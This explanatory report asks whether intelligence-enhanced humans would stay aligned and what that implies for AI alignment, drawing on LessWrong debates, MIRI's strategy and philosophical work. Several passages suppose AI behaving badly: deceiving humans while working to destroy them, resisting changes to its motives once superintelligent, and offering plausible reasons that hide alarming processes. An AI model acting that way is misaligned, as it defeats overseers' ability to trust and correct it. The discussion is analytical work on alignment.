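# Would much smarter humans stay aligned, and what would that show about aligning AI?

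## How the question arose and the terms it uses

Some researchers who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) propose making humans much smarter first and having them do the hard work of making AI safe. The proposal assumes that these smarter humans would keep decent values. Some critics doubt this, while others accept it and ask why people could not place similar trust in machines.

A person or machine is aligned if it reliably tries to act in ways compatible with the welfare of people in general. An aligned agent can still fail at what it tries to do, as a kind surgeon with a shaky hand might. Human enhancement means using genetic, medical or technical means to raise a person's intelligence above what it would otherwise have been. Some writers call this human intelligence amplification, or HIA. The term does not cover improvements of character. People argue about treatments that would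 raise a person's intelligence but leave their loyalties and vanity unchanged, which count as enhancement under this definition.

### The exchange of 2023

The question took its present form on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk. Nate Soares posts there as So8res. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit and one of the oldest organisations working on alignment. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, posted on 25 October 2023, So8res (2023) complained that AI had stopped being a science of minds. Engineers train enormous networks of artificial neurons on enormous amounts of data, and nobody can explain why the resulting machines work. Soares expected that anyone who could see the reasons would find a mess of hacks and coincidences, which he did not want scaled up to superintelligence,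 meaning an intellect far beyond any human one. He advised stopping altogether and finding another route to a transhumanist future, one in which technology carries people past their biological limits. His example was uploading, or whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. He granted that uploading has its own dangers but thought them easier to overcome.

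A commenter who signs as jdp replied that the disagreement was about how far anyone can trust a complex system that nobody can take apart and check piece by piece. jdp read Soares as answering "way less than what's necessary to trust a superintelligence". A brain is also such a system, so the same answer would count against enhanced humans and uploads. jdp told Soares that nobody so frightened of smart machines could be comfortable with "300+ IQ humans walking around with normal status drives and animal instincts".

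jdp drew a smaller conclusion from this than later readers did. The remark was a charge of inconsistency: Soares, jdp wrote, should stop describing himself as a transhumanist who happens to have been disappointed by one technology. jdp even added that the point had no bearing on whether Soares was right about complex systems, only on how carefully he ought to think about them. The case for trusting neural networks rested on other evidence. Researchers can disable parts of a trained network and find later parts compensating for the damage, for instance, and developers can steer a language model's training with principles written in ordinary language.

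The remark took on more importance two months later. On 27 December 2023, Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, posted a review of the long dispute between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano expects experiments on successive AI systems to teach us a good deal about alignment, and Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, does not. Kosoy placed Yudkowsky near those who want to solve the problem on paper. He objected in the comments that paper solutions would fail, and so would tinkering with systems too weak to be dangerous and hoping that the results carry over to strong ones. His message to humanity was "back off and augment". When Kosoy asked how augmented humans would solve the problem, he replied that they could do it however they liked, and that any group that still needed his hints "should wait and augment harder".

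Several readers thought the plan resembled OpenAI's proposal to hand alignment research to future AI systems, and one commenter called Yudkowsky's version the same idea, only worse. Another disagreed, saying that enhancement is a biology problem of making people more intelligent when everyone already presumes they are aligned, while OpenAI's plan is a computer science problem of aligning machines already presumed intelligent. The next commenter offered a crux, the forum's word for a belief that someone could not give up without changing sides in a larger disagreement. If we assume that humans can become more intelligent without becoming misaligned, the commenter wrote, it becomes much easier to argue that we could align AI directly and skip the enhanced humans. The commenter quoted jdp to explain why. The discussion had moved from a charge of inconsistency to an argument that MIRI overrates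 the difficulty of aligning AI.

One participant objected that although today's language models produce good outputs, pessimists think the process that produces them may have nothing to do with caring about anybody. Humans, the participant argued, already care to some degree, and we can expect them to keep caring as long as nobody attempts "really radical rearrangements of brain matter".

### Why MIRI wants a halt and then enhancement

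Yudkowsky's hope for smarter humans predates both threads. In the spring of 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what a pause in AI development would be for if it lasted only a few years. Yudkowsky said that nobody would solve alignment in that time and that he would hope for human intelligence enhancement, though he doubted that genetic engineering could deliver it soon enough. According to a footnote in a later MIRI strategy statement, he and Soares both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability, and should instead enhance human cognition first and let the resulting smarter people work on the problem.

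The reasons are the three obstacles in Soares's title. First, anyone who understands a network well enough to steer it will also see how to make it more powerful, and Soares expects the gains in power to come sooner. Second, regulators cannot tell a real solution from a plausible false one when several companies offer them competing assurances. Third, the theory has to work on the first attempt that matters, because no laboratory test reproduces the situation of an AI able to overpower humanity. Soares compares this to a country considering making a man called Bob its dictator. The country could first let Bob play dictator of a town, but the neighbours could still throw him out, so it would learn little about what he would do with an army.

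Bob, Soares's example of a mind that nobody can verify by testing, is a human being. An enhanced person would pose the same problem and be more capable. MIRI's case for enhancement therefore has to rest on some prior reason to trust the people enhanced, because we could not verify them by testing before they hold power.

A pause alone does not remove the three obstacles if the people using the time are not capable enough, which is the reason for going from pausing to enhancing people. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, a November 2025 essay by someone who works on enhancement, argues that greater ability should help because good outcomes are narrower targets than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing the patient takes knowledge of where to cut and what to do afterwards. The essay also argues that a first mistake with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that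 matches people across most intellectual work, would kill everyone, so trial and error cannot replace foresight. Extra intelligence should therefore help people who aim at a good outcome more than people who only want a large effect.

The essay also uses the reversal test, a device of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Making humanity less intelligent would presumably not lower the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so raising it probably lowers the risk. The author admits that this is no proof. The test also compares only neighbouring levels, so it can support a small increase in intelligence but gives no information about a large one.

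*HIA and X-risk part 1* tries to answer the worry that increasing the number of clever people would increase the number building dangerous AI, which is a different worry from jdp's. The essay replies that cleverer researchers would see the danger more easily, and that work on AGI would be harder to justify if many obviously abler people warned against it. The worry and the replies both concern what enhanced people would believe and which jobs they would take, and both assume that these people would want roughly what decent people want now. The first reason the essay gives for supporting the plan in general is that Yudkowsky recommends it.

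### Routes to enhancement

Four routes come up again and again, and none of them is close to producing the people MIRI has in mind.

Embryo selection is the method closest to practical use. A couple using in vitro fertilisation have the DNA of several embryos read and the one with the best predicted score implanted. Some American companies already sell predictions of intelligence. The gain per generation is small. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so if the predictable differences among a couple's embryos had a standard deviation of 4 IQ points, choosing the best of ten would add about 6 points. Repeating the selection over several generations would add more, and one participant in these discussions estimated that it could take up to a century or two to produce much smarter people.

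Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly instead of selecting among embryos that differ by chance. In 2018 the first births from edited embryos were announced by the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who had tried to alter a single gene connected with HIV infection and went to prison for the work. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, and nobody has announced the birth of a child edited for intelligence.

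Brain implants let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech. They restore a lost ability but do not raise intelligence. A commenter in the thread under Kosoy's review preferred to connect people to computers from outside the skull, using electrodes on the scalp and sending signals back through sound and light. The commenter expected a small group to get measurable results within months, and also reported once causing a seizure with flashing glasses.

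Emulation is the most distant route and potentially the most powerful. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, and emulating one would take more than a wiring diagram. In 2023 David Dalrymple, a researcher based in Britain, sketched a plan to reach emulation by 2040. At about that time, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave emulation only a 1% chance of arriving before AGI.

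That forecast explains why the halt comes first in MIRI's order. On Manifold, a site for betting with play money, Yudkowsky had asked what the reason would be if AGI turned out well. The leading answer was that the world had held off powerful AI for long enough to develop augmentation, uploading or something similar. The market is weak evidence about the future, but it does show that people who followed the debate saw enhancement as a serious hope that depended on delaying powerful AI.

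### What an IQ of 300 would mean

An IQ score is a person's rank on a test, converted to a number. Test-makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15 points. They assume that scores follow a bell curve, so anyone can calculate how rare a given score should be.

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People at or above it | Expected number among 8 billion |
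|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 1.3 billion |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |
| 300 | 13.3 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 0 |

The highest score among people alive today should therefore be about 195. Among everyone who has ever lived, about 117 billion people by a common estimate, the expected top score is only about 201. A score of 300 is 200 points, or 13.3 standard deviations, above the average, and we would need a population of about 10⁴⁰ to expect one person with that score.

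No test could measure an IQ of 300. Test-makers calibrate their scales on samples of a few thousand volunteers, so scores much above 160 already rest on extrapolation, and at 300 there is nobody to compare the candidate with. A score of 300 also does not mean twice the intelligence of 150, because the scale has no meaningful zero. jdp's figure is best read as "far beyond us".

### Modest and extreme enhancement

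Enhancement is modest if it makes people as intelligent as the smartest humans known, or slightly more so. It is extreme if it takes them far beyond anything observed in a human. Psychologists can study whether very intelligent people are kinder or crueller than others, which gives some evidence about modest enhancement. There is nobody to study for extreme enhancement, so predictions about it depend entirely on arguments from how brains and motives work.

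The two sides often have different degrees of enhancement in mind. When *HIA and X-risk part 1* imagines "millions of geniuses" working on cancer and ageing, it imagines more people of a kind that already exists, and the reversal test supports no more than that. The participant who expected humans to go on caring made an exception for radical changes to the brain. jdp was talking about much more extreme enhancement, as was a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter feared that even the nicest human, if uploaded, made superintelligent and left to run for what would feel like millions of years, might destroy everyone else by accident. Others there replied that such a capable mind should also be far better at avoiding mistakes, and that many people with differing values could be uploaded and enhanced slowly together, so that none got too far ahead.

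The method of enhancement also matters. Embryo selection would keep enhancement modest for generations, and each new cohort would grow up among parents and teachers who could see how it turned out. An emulation could be copied and run faster than any brain, which would add power that IQ doesn't measure, even if the emulation were no smarter than the original person.

Yudkowsky does not specify how much enhancement is needed. His test is whether people have got "past the point of expecting things to work that sometimes don't work". This is a standard of judgement, and a modest gain might or might not meet it. If people fall short, he says to augment harder, and he sets no upper limit. By following that instruction, a programme that began with modest enhancement could reach extreme enhancement without anyone having decided to pursue it.

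## What it means for a human to be aligned, and to stay aligned

The claim that much smarter humans would stay aligned can mean that they would stay aligned with their own earlier values, with a particular employer or ruler, with the welfare of people in general, or with what is morally right. Evidence for one of these claims may give no support to the others. In this report, "aligned" without a qualifier means aligned with the welfare of people in general.

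### Four senses of aligned

A person stays aligned with her earlier values if she ultimately cares about the same things after enhancement as before it. If what she ultimately cares about changes, that is value drift, which counts as a failure when judged by her earlier values. A surgeon who moves into vaccine research because it saves more lives has changed her plans but hasn't drifted, because she still cares about saving lives. A torturer whose values stay the same also meets this standard, so meeting it shows only that the treatment preserved a person's values, not that those values were good. The standard doesn't apply to people enhanced as embryos, who had no earlier values to keep. For them, staying aligned can only mean growing up with values as decent as other people's.

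In technical work on AI, alignment often means alignment with a principal, the person or body on whose behalf someone acts. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. His example is a human assistant who buys apples because she believes her employer likes them, when he actually prefers oranges. She is still aligned with him because she was trying to do what he wanted. Knowing him better would make her a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. Her reasons for doing what he wants also matter. She may share his goals, or she may only want the salary, which she would need less and less if she became far more capable than he is.

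Very large differences in intelligence create a further difficulty. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, illustrates it with imaginary humans who serve ants. If the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, they may start farming anteaters and releasing them next to the colonies, which the ants could neither foresee nor understand afterwards. If the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, they can lead an ant infected with a fungus away from its colony but cannot develop a drug against the fungus, and many colonies collapse. If the humans do what the ants would want with better understanding, a council of humans has to decide what that is. Conitzer is writing about superintelligent AI and finds no completely satisfactory arrangement. An ordinary employer would have the same trouble instructing even a loyal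 human who was extremely enhanced.

The hope for enhancement depends on smarter humans being aligned with the welfare of people in general, which is easy to confuse with having human values. In *3. Uploading*, a LessWrong post about emulated people, RogerDearnaley (2023) complains of readers who assume that humans must be aligned with human values because they have them. Stalin had human values, and they included power for himself. Wanting food, safety and admiration for oneself is different from wanting other people to have them, which RogerDearnaley notes is unusual enough among humans to have its own name, love.

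Finally, a person might be aligned with what is morally right, whatever anyone happens to want. Evolution favoured values that helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not those values were correct. Philosophers call this reasoning evolutionary debunking, and *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what it implies for AI alignment. If the reasoning is sound, an enhanced person could keep every ordinary human value and still be morally mistaken. If there are no moral truths, nobody can be aligned in this sense, and we still have to ask whose values should count.

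### Good outcomes and good intentions

The participant in the 2023 thread who expected humans to go on caring accused the other side of conflating outcome alignment with intent alignment. An agent is outcome-aligned if what it does turns out well, and intent-aligned if it means well. On the pessimists' picture, today's language models are only outcome-aligned, and a much smarter one might fill the world with patterns of text. This would not be a loss of good intent, since the model never had any. The participant thought humans are at least somewhat intent-aligned.

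Good outcomes require both good intentions and the ability to carry them out. Enhancement increases ability, so unless it also changes what people want, it should make a well-meaning person's work more beneficial and a malicious person's more harmful. A person's record before enhancement is therefore an uncertain guide to how she will behave afterwards. She may have behaved well because she cares about others or because she feared the police, and only the first reason is likely to last once the police can no longer stop her.

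A human can be merely outcome-aligned, like the man who behaves well out of fear, and pessimists suspect the same of language models. We have some reason to think most people are not like him, since each of us knows firsthand what it is to care about someone, and other people have similar brains. But the participant said "at least somewhat", and a great deal depends on how much that is.

### Three ways of turning out badly

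An enhanced human might have been bad from the start. In that case, the treatment only increases how much harm she can do. The relevant evidence is what we can learn about her character beforehand, and the remedy is to enhance someone else.

Alternatively, she may have had dispositions that never showed because she lacked the means to act on them. An accountant who would rob his clients if he were certain of getting away with it may retire with a spotless record because he never was certain. We would learn little more about him from a longer record of the same kind. We would learn more from studying people who suddenly gained power or escaped scrutiny. The remedy is to keep some obstacles in place, for instance by enhancing many people together so that the others can still stop any one of them.

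The third possibility is that her values change, either because the treatment disturbs her brain or because her reasoning leads her to new ones. Even perfect screening beforehand would not catch this, since there would be nothing wrong to find. We would need to compare the same people before and after treatment, and to proceed in steps small enough for someone to notice a change while it was still possible to stop or reverse it.

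RogerDearnaley worries about psychopaths, about anyone whom power can corrupt, and even about very moral people, who might become autocrats prescribing every detail of other people's lives. A very moral person could become an autocrat without her values changing. Perhaps she always wanted others to live as she thought best, but could previously only give advice. The saying that power corrupts covers both her and someone whose values change after gaining power. The difference matters when planning an enhancement programme, because better screening might catch her but would miss someone whose values had yet to change.

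### Three test cases

The table applies the four senses to three imaginary people.

| Enhanced person | Own earlier values | A principal | Welfare of people in general | What is morally right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A callous genius whose values never change | Aligned | Aligned only while it pays | Not aligned | Not aligned, on nearly any moral view |
| A kind person who arrives at views we find repugnant | Depends on how she got there | Has none | Trying to be, by her own idea of welfare | Disputed |
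| A loyal official who serves a bad ruler | Aligned, if he always prized loyalty | Aligned | Not aligned | Not aligned, on nearly any moral view |

The callous genius is dangerous because his values are stable. If researchers proved that enhancement never causes value drift, their proof would guarantee that he stays callous. An argument that humans keep their values therefore supports trusting enhanced humans only if the people chosen for enhancement had good values to begin with.

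The kind person is harder to judge. She might begin by wanting nobody to suffer and conclude, after enhancement, that everyone should live in an experience machine, a device that feeds the brain a blissful imaginary life, whether they consent or not. If she always cared only about how lives feel from the inside and has just discovered that the machine works, her values have not drifted. They have drifted if she used to care about consent and contact with reality and no longer does. In a middle case, her earlier values conflicted, and she resolved the conflict in a way they did not dictate. She means well in all three cases, but most of the people she wants to help would fight her plan.

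Our revulsion counts against her, but not very much. Three centuries ago, plenty of decent people would have been revolted by opinions that most of their descendants now hold about heresy or the authority of husbands. If smarter people discover moral truths, some of those truths may look repugnant to us. So we can't have both moral discovery and a guarantee against repugnant conclusions. Such a guarantee would require enhanced humans to stay aligned with the values we have now, including the mistaken ones.

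The official is trying to do what his ruler wants, so he fully meets Christiano's definition. According to Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has divided people who worry about AI into two camps. The "Orthodox" camp fears AI that deceives humans while it works to destroy them. The "Reform" camp, which includes Aaronson, fears at least as much that bad people will use powerful AI as a weapon. A bad ruler could use an enhanced official in the same way. *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment*, a forum essay, predicts that the leaders of AI projects will first try to make AI obey particular people, because that looks easier and safer than instilling good values. A government paying for an enhancement programme would be tempted to do the same. The official's unlimited loyalty was a fault from the start, but the people choosing candidates might well mistake it for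 a qualification.

### How good an enhanced human must be

Ordinary people lie to each other, compete for jobs and go to war, so a promise that enhanced humans will be no worse than the rest of us is not obviously reassuring. RogerDearnaley concludes that no human is aligned, not even the best. He requires an aligned agent to have no self-interested desires and to protect itself only so that it can keep helping others. Even very good parents are not that selfless towards their children, and he compares such a being to an angel. *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, another forum essay, makes the milder point that evolved creatures can be allies through mutual help, but are never fully aligned with one another because they have selfish desires.

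The angelic standard is too strict for most purposes. A surgeon can care about money and praise, as long as she wants to keep her patients alive reliably enough that those motives don't get in the way. Likewise, an aligned person only has to act in ways compatible with the welfare of others, which leaves room for a private life. The angelic standard becomes necessary when nobody can stop the person from doing harm.

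Yudkowsky has described one form of the alignment problem as building a machine that would be safe to leave in charge of all the future galaxies, with no human able to interfere. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that no given human looks especially safe by that standard either. People have never had identical values, and they get along partly because checks and balances mean they don't have to trust one another with absolute power. Carlsmith suggests that much of what looks like a problem about values is a problem about the balance of power. The problem remains, in his view, because many powerful agents who are all indifferent to us could still treat us badly.

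A commenter under the essay disputed that powerful beings with different values are inherently bad for us. If they were, population growth would be bad for us too, because each newborn is someone who does not share our values exactly and who reduces our share of power. Hardly anyone would prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion for that reason. The commenter granted that things could go badly if the newcomers were warlike or formed a natural coalition against everyone else. The example works because no newborn is much more powerful than the people already here, so it supports modest enhancement of many people better than extreme enhancement of a few.

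The standard a person must meet therefore rises with how much power they have that others cannot check. A modestly enhanced chemist at a university, under the same laws as her colleagues, needs to be about as decent as they are. The people in MIRI's plan would also be researchers, but they would be designing a superintelligence, and whoever designs it may be able to decide whom it serves. Their research alone could give them decisive power, so we should hold them to a higher standard.

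### Whether a normal person's values are good enough

Some writers think most people would count as aligned even if they ruled the world. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that if a superintelligence did the will of almost any psychologically normal human, the result would be acceptable for humans. If that person were even slightly inclined towards impartial benevolence, the commenter thought, the result would probably be much better than the present, above all for the very poor. The same reasoning applies to a human who became superintelligent. The commenter was far less sure that the result would be acceptable for animals, given how people already treat them on factory farms. Kosoy relied on similar confidence in people when she wrote, in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, that AI could prove far harder to align than kind people are to breed,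 since nature has produced such people already.

One objection comes from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. He argues that if the values steering the future lacked a single ingredient, such as our dislike of boredom, the future might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever, which he considers worthless. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be content with such a future, or with life in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends may be no better than a machine that turns the galaxies into paperclips. Similarly, classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to remove suffering. They agree about nearly every ordinary decision, but given unlimited power, the former would fill the universe with bliss and the latter would empty it.

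The strength of this objection depends on how agreement between people breaks down. Suppose that two people, Ann and Ben, score all possible futures, and that their scores have a correlation of 0.9 and together follow a two-dimensional bell curve. If Ann picks a future that she rates 5 standard deviations above the average, Ben should expect to rate it at 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so he loses only a little. But if their scores agree only among familiar futures and are unrelated among strange ones, and Ann picks a strange one, Ben should expect a future no better than a random arrangement of matter. Imperfect agreement therefore leads to disaster only if it fails among the futures that a powerful person would seek out. Carlsmith says that the fragility argument needs a much fuller account of when and why this happens. He treats the hope that humans would converge on similar values after enough reflection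 as equally undefended, though he thinks a great many humans would produce something far better than a world of paperclips.

Selfishness need not prevent alignment either, if selfish wants can be fully satisfied. Someone who owned a galaxy could satisfy all of hers with a small part of it and use the rest to act on her weaker, kinder wishes. RogerDearnaley doubts this, because dictators do not step down once they have enough luxury. They also want security, deference and the power to make others do things the way they think is right, all of which require other people's submission.

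Another reply is that some people want terrible things for others and would still want them even if they had a galaxy's worth of resources. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14% agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. These respondents also chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. Religious upbringing alone does not explain these views. A forum commenter who helped run a survey on the same subject gave figures of about 16 to 19% for Chinese respondents, and most people in China are atheist or agnostic.

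People who endorse eternal torture in a questionnaire would not necessarily carry it out, and some would surely recoil if they had to watch. But the questions were repeated, so it is unlikely that these people simply misread one. If the figures are even roughly right, about one randomly chosen ruler in eight would start out in favour of eternal torture. A random group of ten would have about a 69 to 78% chance of including at least one such person, but the others could refuse, which is another reason to prefer many enhanced people to one.

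In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a defender of the essay argued that the worst dangers come from fanatics and malevolent people rather than from "pure conquerors". A conqueror who wants territory or glory has no reason to torment anyone forever, and in principle he remains open to reflection and compromise, whereas a fanatic regards compromise as betrayal. Another commenter thought this was too lenient toward respectable opinion. Psychologically normal people who are sure they mean well can still help with a massacre. For example, Western powers that saw themselves as defending freedom encouraged the anti-communist killings in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966 and provided intelligence support. Between 500,000 and 1 million people died.

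Even people with no creed to impose may not live up to the values they profess. Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that humans fall far short of their own moral standards. A person who ends up ruling the world is also unlikely to be typical, since decent people are less inclined to try. In a forum discussion of that piece, one contributor accepted that someone who seizes power probably has worse values than average, but suggested that human values may vary so little that this person would not be very far below the average. The survey of attitudes to hell is evidence against that suggestion, because someone who wants everybody to be comfortable has very different values from someone who wants eternal torture for 1% of humanity, or 80 million people.

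If the alternative is extinction, the optimists are probably right about most people. Most of us would rather live under a vain and partial ruler than not live at all. But their case rests on the typical person, and the danger comes from the minority who would be worse than no ruler. A programme that enhances a handful of people can choose its candidates, so it does not have to accept a typical person or risk getting one of that minority. It would have to rely on interviews and records, though, and the candidates would know which answers would disqualify them.

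## The argument from enhanced humans to AI

People who would trust enhanced humans but not AI often point out that nobody understands how AI systems work inside, but nobody understands brains well enough to read a person's values from her neurons either. The commenter who used jdp's remark against MIRI's pessimism in 2023 reasoned from this similarity, in an argument we can set out as three premises and a conclusion.

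1. Enhanced humans would stay aligned.
2. Nobody could verify this by analysing their brains part by part, so we can sometimes trust a mind as it grows smarter without understanding it in detail.
3. AI systems resemble brains in the respects that matter here, or are easier to study.

Therefore, our lack of detailed understanding does not by itself show that aligning AI is impossible.

### What the argument proves

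Someone could accept all of this and still expect, for other reasons, that AI will kill everyone. The argument shows only that "nobody can align AI" doesn't follow from "nobody understands AI".

In a similar case from medicine, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Anyone who believes that we should never trust a drug without knowing its mechanism has to explain what was wrong with trusting aspirin. One counterexample refutes a general rule, so a single kind of opaque mind that stays decent as it grows smarter would refute the rule that no opaque mind can. That argument doesn't need the claim that AI resembles brains. The claim is needed to refute the narrower rule that opaque machines can't stay aligned, because no fact about humans alone could refute a rule about machines. It is also needed to give a positive reason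 to trust AI, just as aspirin's success is a reason to take an unknown white powder only if the powder resembles aspirin in the right ways.

The premise about inspection also moves from whether opaque minds would stay aligned to whether people could trust them. Even if enhanced humans would stay aligned, relying on one would be reckless if nobody had any reason to expect this beforehand. So the premise needs a reason for trust other than inspection, and how much of the argument carries over to AI depends on what that reason is.

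No one has observed what the first premise describes either, and the commenter in 2023 introduced it as an assumption. A critic can escape the argument by denying this premise, but can then no longer recommend enhancement as the way to solve alignment.

### The reverse form

jdp's original charge runs the argument backwards. If our lack of detailed understanding disqualifies AI, it must disqualify every mind that we understand no better. We understand brains no better, so whoever rejects AI on this ground must also distrust enhanced humans.

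Academic philosophers have a similar dispute about the much simpler software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold such software to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Psychologists have found evidence of how little people know about their own choices. In one experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most of them didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

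The reverse form shows that two beliefs conflict unless there is a relevant difference between humans and AI, but it doesn't show which belief is false. Someone could resolve the conflict by trusting both enhanced humans and AI, or by trusting neither. A pessimist who trusts neither would have to oppose enhancement as well as AI, which leaves alignment to people of ordinary ability. MIRI thinks they would fail, but the pessimist's position would still be consistent. It would even be consistent to trust AI alone, on the grounds that machines are easier to examine and have no animal drives.

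jdp is right that anyone terrified of opaque minds should be uneasy about people with an IQ of 300. But someone can fear both enhanced humans and AI and still choose the one they have reason to think is less frightening. When Soares recommended uploading, he called its dangers more surmountable than those of AI, but he didn't claim that uploads are safe.

### Trust without inspection

MIRI's reason is shared biology, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs do not, because the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else. Enhanced people would also have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's motives would be vastly different from a human's, even if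 the AI were trained to sound like us.

On this view, people trust an enhanced person because they know what she was like before and because she is built like billions of other people whose behaviour they know, not because of anything they have found by looking inside her brain. An AI has neither a human starting point nor a human brain, so these reasons don't apply to it. A commenter on Soares's 2023 post made a similar point about experience. People have always lived under the power of other people, and have learned from this that most people care about one another, even if we can't explain how this comes about. No AI has yet been in a position to show that it would treat us well once it had power over us.

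The philosopher Scott Hill makes the reply more precise. In *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics* (2024), he answers Zerilli and colleagues without disputing that AI may be as transparent as people are. His argument rests on how the hidden processes behave. Those in humans evolved slowly and in similar environments, and they are relatively stable, uniform from person to person, and safe. However little we know about how people make decisions, nobody is going to decide to turn the universe into paperclips. The hidden processes in AI change quickly and differ from system to system, and if the pessimists are right, they could lead to such a decision. Giving plausible reasons for its choices, as people do, would not make an AI safer, because the reasons might only disguise what would otherwise have alarmed us.

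The reply succeeds as a point of logic. We can trust some people without inspecting them, but that doesn't mean we can trust an AI the same way, any more than aspirin's good record shows that the white powder is safe. However, the reply also implies the modest conclusion of the original argument. If shared biology can justify trust in a mind that nobody has inspected, then the lack of inspection isn't disqualifying by itself. MIRI's objection to AI must therefore be that AI is opaque and also lacks any other good ground for trust. Optimists can answer by looking for such a ground, perhaps a long record of good behaviour or a training method that dependably produces decent values. Hill leaves room for this. He thinks there might be no relevant difference left if there were one kind of opaque AI, if it changed as slowly as we do, and if long observation had shown it to be as predictable as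 people are.

Hill also considers the opposite case, in which new and diverse kinds of humans appear as fast as new AI systems do. They come from equally varied environments and starting instructions, and their hidden processes might be just as indifferent to human concerns. Hill says we should not entrust our decisions to them either. He isn't writing about enhancement, but his case shows the limits of relying on shared biology as a reason to trust enhanced humans. A child whose parents chose her from ten embryos is an ordinary human being. But an upload whose engineers have rearranged its circuits several times in a year may have only its past in common with ordinary humans, so their record gives no assurance about how it would behave.

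Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to the people they want to create, who would be one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. They say that such people would not have to keep their minds intact while growing into superintelligences millions of times larger. Their reply covers modest enhancement, while jdp's remark was about extreme enhancement, so both may be right. But each further round of enhancement would weaken the reply, because it would take people further from the humans whose behaviour we know. Yudkowsky advises augmenting harder if the first attempt falls short, but if people kept doing that, the reply would eventually no longer apply.

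*Why would making humans smarter help?* attaches conditions even to modest enhancement. It grants that people could reasonably worry about a power grab, and that any group building a superintelligence would have problems with incentives and with members who pursue their own ends. It says these problems should be tractable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic, enhancement goes slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution. None of these conditions would be necessary if a human brain guaranteed good conduct. Hill's claim that human processes are safe has a similar weakness, since it rests on a record of people who never had the power to do anything to the universe.

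### Getting values in and keeping them there

Making an aligned superintelligence involves two tasks: getting good values into a mind, and preserving them while the mind becomes much more capable. Human enhancement starts with the first task largely done.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats enhancement as one of four ways to give a superintelligence acceptable motives. *Superintelligence 14*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises them. Designers could write the values in directly, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They could restrict the machine's goals to a narrow domain, or give it a procedure for working out what we value. Or they could start with a creature whose motives are already good and make it smarter, which Bostrom calls augmentation. The other three methods require someone to design a machine's motives.

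Augmentation can go wrong whether or not the original person has good motives. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher notes that repeated enhancement may exaggerate a person's existing flaws. Enhancing a Florence Nightingale might be wonderful, but enhancing a Hitler might be a nightmare. Enhancement might also corrupt someone who began with good motives. A superintelligent human might become an anti-natalist, someone who thinks it wrong to bring new people into the world, and conclude that annihilating humanity would be the morally best outcome.

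Bostrom calls getting values into a machine the value-loading problem. *Superintelligence 20*, a later post from the same reading group, quotes him on the dilemma this creates. An unintelligent agent may be unable to represent any value meaningful to humans, but if its makers wait until it is superintelligent, it may be able to resist changes to its motives. An adult volunteer already has values from her genes and upbringing, so nobody has to solve this problem for her.

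A critic of optimism about AI has argued that children are easy to raise because evolution made them ready to want chocolate, politics and cooperation. Parents who adopted an alien child with an inborn love of sorting pebbles might use rewards to teach it their language, but it might still care only about pebbles. If enhanced humans stayed decent, engineers would therefore learn very little about how to make a machine decent in the first place. They would learn that a physical system can have both good values and great intelligence, which few people deny.

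They might learn much more about keeping values. jdp, explaining a common worry, pointed out that the world corrects mistaken beliefs but doesn't necessarily correct mistaken values. An engineer who is wrong about the strength of steel will see her bridge fall down. Nothing comparable happens if her values are slightly distorted, and the distortion could grow as she acts in increasingly unfamiliar situations. If a group of people became far smarter and still cared about others, that would be good evidence that becoming smarter doesn't always distort a mind's values in this way.

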